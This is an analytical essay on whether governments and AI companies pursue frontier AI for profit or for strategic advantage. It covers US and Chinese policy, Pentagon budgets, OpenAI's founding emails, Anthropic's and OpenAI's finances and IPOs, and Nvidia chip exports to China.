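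On 4 October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States ahead. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a post from a month later in which he promised to work with American states that wanted to become "RICH", and did not mention China. Many communities were objecting to the electricity and water that data centres use, and money is a more natural argument for them than the balance of power. Trump seems to have both motives and to choose which to stress according to his audience.

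### Does Beijing want the most capable AI or the most widely used?

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan described AI as both a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth. It set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about 150 billion dollars at the time).

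China's more recent policy concentrates on the use of AI. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council set targets of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The council wants AI used in factories, laboratories, shops, hospitals and government offices. The Communist Party's proposals for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) call on China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. They also call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and a few other technologies.

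In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. China specialists disagree about whether China's government is trying to build AGI, but there is some evidence of a Chinese effort. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The city of Beijing supports an institute devoted to AGI, and the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has described AGI as his goal.

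People who doubt that the state has such a goal reply that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which might be little more than a good chatbot. They can also point out that President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to orient AI towards applications, and that a company founder's ambitions don't show what the government wants.

The written policies support the doubters, but China may also be emphasising what it is able to do. It has roughly a tenth of America's computing power, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cited in Business Standard. Chinese companies partly make up for this through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A government that cannot yet build the most capable model has good reason to set targets for something else. China's investment in chips doesn't show whether it wants the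 most capable model or wide use, because both require chips. If it obtained many more, how it distributed them would be better evidence. It would probably concentrate them in one or two laboratories if it wanted the most capable model, and spread them among many companies if it mainly wanted wide use.

A country could pursue AI Plus to strengthen its economy, its military or both, so Beijing's emphasis on wide use doesn't show that it cares more about prosperity than power. If Ding and Dafoe are right that a broad industrial base determined who gained militarily from electricity, spreading AI through the economy is a sensible way to seek power.

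### Public and private money

The four largest American builders of data centres plan to spend far more than any government has publicly set aside for AI. After the companies' first-quarter results, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending in 2026. Some of them later raised their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the total at 720 to 740 billion dollars at the end of October, with 220 billion from Amazon, about 200 billion from Alphabet, 170 billion from Microsoft and about 140 billion from Meta.

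The largest public sums are defence requests. The Pentagon requested 29.5 billion dollars, mostly for secure data centres and chips that the government would own (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). It also asked for more than 74 billion for drones and defences against them, triple the previous year's level (Edwards, 2026, *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*). In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he wanted about 50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

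| Money | Amount ($ billion) | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | about 725 | 2026 | Mainly chips and data centres, worldwide |
| Pentagon request for AI computing | 29.5 | Fiscal year 2027 | Data centres, chips and an industrial investment fund |
| Pentagon request for drones and counter-drone technology | over 74 | Fiscal year 2027 | Mostly equipment, only part of which is AI |
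| Hegseth's October request | about 50 | One-time | Autonomous systems, possibly overlapping with the 74 |
| China's third national chip fund | about 48 | From 2024, over many years | Chip manufacturing and equipment |
| China's national AI investment fund | about 8 | From 2025, over many years | AI companies |

The four companies plan to spend about $25 for every dollar the Pentagon requested for AI computing. If all the drone money in the 2027 request counts as AI, the ratio falls to about 7 to 1. Adding Hegseth's $50 billion, assuming none of it is already counted, lowers it to a little under 5 to 1. The first ratio is the most useful for frontier AI because it covers public spending on the same sort of chips and buildings that companies use to train models.

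The totals behind these ratios are incomplete. The companies' total includes some warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but excludes their researchers' salaries and other companies' investments. SpaceX alone plans to invest 88.1 billion this year, some of it presumably in rockets, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. The public total omits secret programmes, tax breaks and federal purchases of ordinary AI software. It also omits civilian AI research, but federal agencies spent at most a few billion dollars a year on that in the early 2020s, so including it would hardly change the ratios.

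The defence figures are also only requests. Trump's administration hoped to get 350 billion dollars of defence money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but senior Republicans in Congress resisted. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) points out that the White House sent Congress an emergency request for 87.6 billion dollars in June, weeks after Trump had ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The request included no dedicated money for the AI software they would need. The nearest item was 5.1 billion dollars for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without further detail. Lackey has an interest in the outcome because his company sells military planning software, but the lack of a dedicated item in the request is not a matter of opinion.

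Congress was willing to pay for military technology in general. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about 92 billion dollars more than the administration's regular request, for priorities that included drones, munitions and ships. It wanted steady annual increases and criticised one-time payments. The members evidently saw a threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but AI had to compete for funding with older ways of meeting it.

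If the US government received the whole $29.5 billion for AI computing, it would account for about 4 percent of the total spent by the government and the four companies. That is less than its 10 percent share of chip purchases in 1978, when it had already lost most of its influence over the chip industry.

The Chinese state probably pays for a larger part of its country's AI. Its two national funds hold about 56 billion dollars to invest over many years, while the four American companies plan to spend about 13 times as much in 2026 alone. But those funds are only part of Chinese public support. In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years, and local governments have their own funds. Bank of America forecast in mid-2025 that AI capital spending in China would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, including as much as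 400 billion from the government. At 400 billion, the state's share would be more than half, although the total would be less than 100 billion dollars. Such forecasts are rough, because Chinese authorities often combine AI with other projects.

Washington's low spending is weak evidence that it cares less about its lead than Trump claims, because a government that wants to be ahead has little reason to pay for data centres that companies will build anyway. A collapse in private investment would be a fairer test. If Washington then paid to continue the build-up at a loss, that would show how much it valued the lead. If it let the build-up shrink, that would suggest the September speeches were exaggerated.

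### Cheaper ways to change the pace

Governments can speed up private investment without paying for much of it. Suppose a company has built a 20-billion-dollar data centre and raises capital at 10 percent a year. If the building stands idle for six months while the company waits for a permit or a grid connection, the delay costs 1 billion dollars in capital, not counting the value the chips lose as they become outdated. Removing that delay would be worth as much to the company as a billion-dollar subsidy and would cost the treasury very little.

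Trump has used this method repeatedly. The official page for the *AI Action Plan* lists an order of 23 July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres. Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reports a July 2026 interview in which he said that the industry needed twice as much electricity as the country then had, and that he had solved the problem by letting companies build their own power plants. He claimed that the United States would otherwise be in last place. That is hard to believe, since American companies led before he adopted the policy, but a shortage of electricity can delay a data centre. Several Chinese provinces also helped with energy in 2025, cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

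Light regulation works similarly. In the same interview Trump said that AI needed some guard rails but that "you want to do as little as possible". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on controls and outside audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Such a policy mainly affects work that a strict regulator would have delayed or forbidden, and does little for a company that is short of chips.

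Chip policy can slow a rival as well as help domestic companies. *America's AI Action Plan* includes commitments to restore chip manufacturing in the United States and to close loopholes in export controls. In the formula V + k(V − W), restoring manufacturing raises V, the country's own gain. Closing the loopholes lowers W, the rival's gain, and may lower V too, because American companies lose sales. A government that cared only about its own economy would have much less reason to want the controls.

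Permits, power plants and light regulation mostly speed up what companies already want to build, which so far means large general models and the data centres to run them. These measures do much less to change what companies choose to build. When a government wants something different, it usually has to buy it.

### What the armed forces want built

The Pentagon's budget shows a strong preference for large numbers of cheap machines. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down 53.6 billion dollars of the 2027 request, which appears to be part of the 74 billion for drones. About 16.9 billion would go to drones and other unmanned systems, 14.4 billion to defences against drones, 13.5 billion to moving supplies under attack, and 4.3 billion to staff and institutions. Only 4.5 billion, about 8 percent, is for "collaborative autonomy", which would let many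 machines work together.

In December 2025 the Pentagon started a programme to buy about 340,000 small drones for 1 billion dollars, or roughly 2,900 dollars each. A drone that cheap can carry only a small computer, and an enemy may jam its radio link to a larger one. The armed forces therefore have a reason to want small models that can recognise a target or steer without outside help. A company selling to office workers can instead run its model in a data centre and make it as large as customers will pay for.

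This demand comes from recent combat as well as from the race with China. The United States began a war with Iran in February 2026, and the Senate committee criticised the armed forces for applying the lessons of modern battlefields slowly. Armies have seen what cheap drones do in combat and want more of them. Still, the Pentagon's preference for drones looks strong. Emil Michael, its technology chief, has said that if Congress refuses the extra money, the department may give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. That is better evidence of its priorities than a speech, though it would be stronger if the department had already given up the weapons.

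The armed forces want large models too. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay and from several suppliers. One of its aims is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. The Pentagon once bought chips that civilians could not afford, but it is now trying to get AI tools that office workers already have. For most of these tasks the agencies are to adapt commercial products, so they are following the direction the companies choose.

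Military demand may encourage some kinds of safety research, because commanders want weapons that follow orders. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable and controllable, including the ability to monitor and correct a system. This demand for control partly answers Vinge's worry that rivals will favour machines with fewer rules, although a weapon that obeys its own side can still be dangerous to everybody else. The memorandum also requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and the limits in that directive will affect which designs companies can sell.

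The Chinese armed forces seem to have had similar interests. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that Chinese military units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles made up the largest group. The report estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Public contracts leave out secret work, and the estimate is old, but it suggests military purchases were a small part of Chinese AI as well.

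### States that want AI of their own

Many smaller states can't realistically hope to lead in AI but fear depending on whoever does. They want what officials call sovereign AI, meaning models, data centres or chips that no foreign government or company can take away. India approved about 1.25 billion dollars for a national AI programme in 2024, partly to give its own developers access to computing. The European Commission said in 2025 that it would try to raise 200 billion euros for AI, including 20 billion for very large data centres. These governments are mainly trying to avoid a loss, much like the country in Clancy and Naugle's example that buys fighter aircraft it cannot build. They might build AI even if it is unprofitable and they have no wish to lead.

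Full independence in AI is extremely expensive, so most governments pay for only part of it. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model whose design and training data anyone can inspect. They trained it on a public supercomputer in Switzerland that uses processors from the American company Nvidia. Switzerland can keep using the model even if every American AI company stops serving Swiss users, but it would still need foreign chips to train a much larger successor.

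Washington would prefer these countries to buy American technology. Trump's strategy is to spread American chips, models and standards around the world and turn the current US lead into a lasting alliance. That would earn money for American companies and give the US government leverage over the countries that came to rely on them. But when Washington talks openly about dominance, it gives those countries more reason to pay for an alternative.

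The US government also worries about depending on its own companies. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. This could affect what companies build, because a developer that wants to keep the ability to switch off a dangerous model, or to refuse certain uses of it, may have to give up that control to sell to the armed forces. The government has some bargaining power even though it pays for little of the research, but a company with plenty of private customers can afford to refuse.

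## Do AI companies invest for returns or to stop a rival getting there first?

Private companies pay for most of the computing behind frontier AI, so their motives probably affect its pace more than any government's budget does. They compete hard, but that alone doesn't indicate a power motive. The best evidence that some founders had one comes from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's founding emails

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange among messages released through a later lawsuit between the two men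 and on OpenAI's blog.

Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, which Google owned. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He told his co-founders that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, although the missile gap scare had shown that overestimating a rival can also do harm.

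This fear made the founders willing to spend money. When Altman heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's first researchers, he proposed raising everyone's pay, and salaries went from $175,000 to $275,000. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. He contributed $38 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk could not expect a financial return on donations to a nonprofit, although he may also have wanted recognition or simply a safer technology.

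OpenAI's founders began planning a for-profit company when they saw how much computing they would need. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and increase its hardware spending exponentially each year. He thought AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. Nine days later Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's new AI plan, adding that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work and that this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit in 2018 and later a government project.

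The founders then fell out over who would control the new company. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive role. In an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also brought up his own fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Musk called their message the final straw and told them to go off on their own or continue as a nonprofit, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

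The emails are strong evidence of a defensive power motive. The founders set out to keep AGI out of one person's hands, and they turned to profit largely because they needed to pay for computers. Private messages are also harder to dismiss than speeches. But Altman was writing to Musk, whose money he wanted and who already feared Google, so he had a reason to mention Google. Both sides in the lawsuit also had an interest in which emails the public saw. OpenAI, for example, published some to argue that Musk had once wanted a for-profit company himself.

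Rivalry therefore led to OpenAI's founding, but probably not to DeepMind's. OpenAI's example does not show that rivalry started the field, because Altman's argument was that somebody would develop AI anyway.

Musk's lawsuit doesn't help much with the question of motive because, as he has said, the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders later abandoned their original purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of exploiting a charity to get rich, and asked for more than 100 billion dollars for OpenAI's nonprofit arm and for both men's removal. OpenAI replied that he wanted to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. On 18 May 2026, after a trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury took less than two hours, and Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's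 *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

### Founders with the votes

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives a similar reason for building frontier AI. It has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming regardless, and that having developers who care about safety at the frontier is better than leaving the frontier to others. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after criticising OpenAI. People who distrusted the existing laboratories have repeatedly responded by founding another. In most versions of the *Racing to the Precipice* model, more teams make a disaster more likely, even if each new founder is sincere.

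A founder who wants to put competitive position ahead of profit must be able to outvote other shareholders, and several can. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half at Alphabet.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, meant to have five independent trustees, can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance investors' interests against a wider good. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* concludes that the company has insulated itself from investor pressure so it can pursue what it believes is best for humanity.

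The seven founders own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly 9 percent of the company based on its share price and valuation when it went public. Each founder's holding was worth more than 23 billion dollars when the first day of trading closed. They could choose to give up profit for competitive position or safety, but that would cost them a great deal of their own money.

Founder control doesn't seem necessary for very heavy spending on AI. Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder has a majority of the votes, together plan more capital spending in 2026 than Alphabet and Meta do. Of the four, Meta plans to spend the most relative to its revenue, about 70 percent of the 2025 figure. That may reflect Zuckerberg's freedom to act on his own judgement, though he could still be seeking profit.

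### How money alone can produce a race

Executives have defended this spending by arguing that doing too little is the greater risk. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the higher risk.

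These remarks sound like fear of a rival, but a company that cared only about money could make them too. Suppose building too much would waste 50 billion dollars if AI fails, while building too little would cost 200 billion in lost business if it succeeds. To maximise its expected return, a company should build whenever it thinks the chance of success is above one in five. Pichai also argued on commercial grounds that the waste would be small, because Alphabet could use spare data centres for its other businesses.

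The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that profit alone can be reason enough for a company to pay to keep a technology from a rival. Suppose a monopolist earns 10. A new technology would let one rival into the market, after which competition would lower prices and each company would earn 4. If the technology is for sale, the rival will pay up to 4 for it, the amount it would gain by entering, and the monopolist will pay up to 6, the amount it would lose. The monopolist can buy the technology for slightly more than 4 and keep almost 6, which is better than the 4 it would earn alongside the rival. It might do this even if it never intended to use the technology.

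The monopolist's k, the weight it gives to its lead in the formula V + k(V − W), is zero. To an outsider it would still seem to have a power motive, because it pays for something that brings in no new money just so that nobody else can have it. A positive k would only raise the most it is willing to pay. If k were 1, that limit would be 8 instead of 6, ignoring whatever the rival would pay. Outsiders don't know a company's limit, so they can't infer a power motive just from seeing it outbid or outspend a competitor.

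Pre-emption for profit also weakens one of the earlier tests, in which stopping when a rival stops is good evidence of a power motive. The monopolist in this example would also stop bidding if the rival lost interest, because its profits would no longer be under threat.

Gilbert and Newbery's argument works best when a company can shut out a rival with one purchase. If there were two separate ways into the market, blocking both would cost a little over 8, more than the 6 at stake. A company hoping to monopolise AI would have to block many more, including models that anyone can download. The economist Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when the timing of a breakthrough is uncertain, an established company may invest less than a challenger, because the breakthrough would partly replace profits it already has. Google is a plausible example. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design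 behind today's language models, in 2017, but it released a chatbot to the public only after ChatGPT appeared.

The pursuit of profit alone can also draw companies into heavy spending when the leader takes most of a market. Suppose the leader earns 70 and the follower 30, and two equal companies each have an even chance of leading, so each expects 50. If only one company spent an extra 15, it would be sure to lead and could expect to earn 20 more. The other would then do better to match it, because 50 minus 15 is more than the 30 it would earn as the follower. Both end up spending the extra 15 without improving their chances of leading, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

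It is less clear that AI has a permanent winner of this kind. OpenAI had a large early lead with ChatGPT, but Anthropic has overtaken it in revenue. OpenAI's sales grew quickly after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026 and then stalled, largely because customers were unimpressed by GPT-6.2, according to unnamed people in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal. A better model evidently wins customers, but they can leave within months. That gives a company a commercial reason to keep competing, and less reason to believe that falling behind once would be fatal.

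Companies may be doing some of this spending to keep their options open. Suppose a company pays 2 now for land, electricity and a place in the queue for chips. There is a 30 percent chance that demand will be strong, in which case finishing the data centre will bring in 10 after the remaining costs. Otherwise, the company abandons the project. On average it gains 1, although it loses money seven times out of ten. This argument depends on the company being able to abandon the project, so it is weaker for spending the company has already promised to make.

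### The companies' finances

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. An amended version added third-quarter figures. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, and most of its figures come from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers. Anthropic's figures are more authoritative because they appear in an official filing, although companies' quarterly results are normally unaudited.

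| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion (filing) | about $10 billion (press report) |
| Annualised revenue | about $68 billion (four times the third quarter) | about $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion (filing) | about $13.5 billion (unnamed sources) |
| Computing commitments | about $895 billion, half of it due before December 2030 (filing) | about $750 billion by the end of the decade (press report) |

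Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so it is not what a company has earned. Reports of OpenAI's figure also conflict. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near 70 billion dollars, but the Wall Street Journal's sources said it was about 50 billion both then and two months later. The lower figure is easier to believe because revenue of 10 billion for the whole third quarter is only 40 billion a year. Fast growth could plausibly have raised the annualised figure to 50 billion by the end of the quarter, but a rise to 70 billion would be remarkable.

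Profit is enough to explain most of what Anthropic is doing. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 33.2 billion dollars, up from 2.5 billion a year earlier, while its operating loss shrank from 5.2 billion to 1.3 billion, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. It made an operating profit in the second quarter. It blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on 5 billion dollars of expensive short-term computing, which it bought because it couldn't meet customer demand. An ordinary business in that position would also buy more capacity. Anthropic's much larger net loss of 104 billion dollars came mostly from accounting charges caused by the rise in the company's value, not from its operations.

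Even so, Anthropic's commitments due before December 2030 come to about $107 billion a year, more than one and a half times its current annualized revenue. They will pay off only if sales keep growing quickly.

OpenAI's spending is harder to explain by its current business. The company expects about $35 billion in revenue in 2026 and will use up about $45 billion in cash, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish summary of American press reports. That means it spends roughly $2.30 for every dollar it takes in. The cash figure is about 80 percent higher than OpenAI forecast in February. Spread evenly over four years, its computing commitments would cost almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue.

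Forecasts of OpenAI's losses vary widely. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* cites a projection that the company would use up to $115 billion in cash through 2029. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* gives $85 billion for 2028 alone, and NTV gives $40 billion for 2027. With $45 billion for 2026, the three-year total is $170 billion, well above the projection Engadget cites for a longer period. The forecasts were made at different dates, so this total is only a rough guide. According to press accounts from earlier in 2026, OpenAI planned to start generating cash only around 2030.

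Losses like these can still fit a profit motive, but the later profits would have to be very large. If investors buy OpenAI's shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and want a return of 15 percent a year, the company would have to be worth about $2.5 trillion in five years. At a fairly generous price of 25 times yearly profit, it would need to earn $100 billion a year, which only a few companies in the world have ever done. OpenAI has told investors that its revenue could triple to about $105 billion in 2027, and someone who believes that forecast can invest for money alone.

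### What investors will pay for

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports. Reports from December differ on the later share price. The Wall Street Journal reported that the shares had fallen below the offer price and then risen to 45 percent above it, while a summary of Financial Times reporting valued the company at about $1.4 trillion, less than it was worth at the offer price. The price was moving so sharply that both reports may have been correct on different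 days.

Anthropic also sold 26 billion dollars of shares privately to seven technology companies. Google and Nvidia each bought 10 billion, and Microsoft bought 1 billion. Google's own models compete directly with Anthropic's, so Google would be unlikely to give Anthropic 10 billion dollars if it mainly wanted to keep a rival from reaching AGI. The purchase makes much more sense as business, because Anthropic spends heavily on Google's cloud services and Google gains if Anthropic's value rises. The shares generally carry no votes, so Google was not buying control, and part of the purchase met an earlier commitment. This is some of the clearest evidence in the industry for the profit motive, at least at the companies that sell computing.

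OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June. It said the sale might take a while because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). OpenAI did not explain, but it could have meant spending in ways that public shareholders would dislike. By December it had postponed the sale until the first half of 2027, according to *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, 聯合新聞網's Chinese-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

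Investors had by then become more cautious about OpenAI. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and unnamed sources said in early December that it had found only $11 billion. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it was not about to run out of money. But a founder willing to spend whatever it takes to win still depends on investors who want a return, unless a government provides the money instead. OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the US government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, but later withdrew the remark.

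### The priority given to automating AI research

Rivalry also seems to affect what the companies build, especially AI that can do AI research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed review of the filing, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve their successors. Mowshowitz adds that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Writing code is only part of research, so this does not mean that Claude did 90 percent of the research.

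Competition makes automated research much more valuable. Suppose a company earns 5 billion dollars a month, and automated research lets it release its next model three months sooner. If the new model raises revenue by 10 percent, the earlier release is worth 1.5 billion to a company without competitors. If a competitor would otherwise have taken a third of the company's sales over those three months, the earlier release also saves 5 billion. It is then worth 6.5 billion, more than four times as much. The company has this incentive even if it cares only about money. If its leaders also believe that a small lead in automated research would keep growing, they have even more reason to prioritize it.

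The companies give up some current revenue to do research. Anthropic says it has more demand than computing power, so every chip it uses for research is one it can't use to serve a paying customer. OpenAI projected in the spring that its computing for research alone would cost roughly 120 billion dollars by 2028, according to The Paypers. But a model that writes good software for customers can also help build the next model, and coding tools have been one of Anthropic's main commercial successes.

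Competition for investors can pull companies away from long research projects. In early December 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the company would go public and face more scrutiny of its business results. NTV reports that he wanted most projects to aim for results within about six months, and that managers were asking staff to put near-term revenue ahead of user growth. In February 2016, Musk also wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months, but to impress the researchers it hoped to hire.

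## When strategic advantage and profit conflict, which one wins?

In six cases since 2022, a government or company seemed to have to choose between revenue and an advantage over a rival. Governments and companies often wanted different things, so it matters who made each decision.

### American chips for China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, which designs most of them, made weaker versions for the Chinese market that stayed just inside the limits. When the government tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20. It also lobbied for looser rules. Profit alone is enough to explain Nvidia's behaviour up to late 2026.

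The government's behaviour is harder to explain. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China as well. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, once as high as 95 percent, fell to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. That summer the administration allowed H20 sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it approved the H200, a much more powerful chip, for 25 percent.

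Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the rules that followed in January 2026. Officials would consider each application individually instead of presuming refusal, as they had before. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for domestic use. The chips also had to be independently tested in the United States, and the government collected its share as a tariff when they arrived there.

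The government restricted chip sales, which it would not have done if it cared only about national income. But it also allowed sales of the H200, which Chinese chips could not yet match, and it probably would have refused if it cared only about its lead. Its share of the revenue is very unlikely to have been the reason for allowing the sales. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 came to $2.4 billion, which would have brought in at most $600 million, and the federal government spends around $7 trillion a year.

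Trade bargaining explains more of the US decision to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that resuming H20 sales was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American factories need for cars and weapons. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, adds that the Commerce Department held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Giving up some of the US lead in chips to get magnets for weapons is also a security decision, so this case is not simply a conflict between power and profit.

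Lobbying may also have influenced the decision. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for the sales for months and had a good relationship with Trump. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat in Congress, says Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards a White House ballroom came months before the H200 approval. The timing does not show that the gift influenced the decision. But if lobbying did change the policy, Nvidia's profit motive was partly behind what looks like the state's choice.

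On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed in November that companies had asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips, and that the government had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Exports were therefore not minimal because Washington had held back.

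He also seems to have wanted the sales to happen. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he had pressed his staff to approve them faster. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the Chinese internet companies Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes to the proposed conditions, and the lawyer passed their suggestions on to US agencies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of them. Few chips had reached China, largely because Beijing was keeping them out.

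Washington tightened its policy again on 16 November, limiting chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The next day, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, without saying why. Both decisions followed a scandal involving Huang and a customer that US officials were investigating over possible smuggling, which the customer denies. Political pressure may therefore explain them better than a new assessment of Chinese power.

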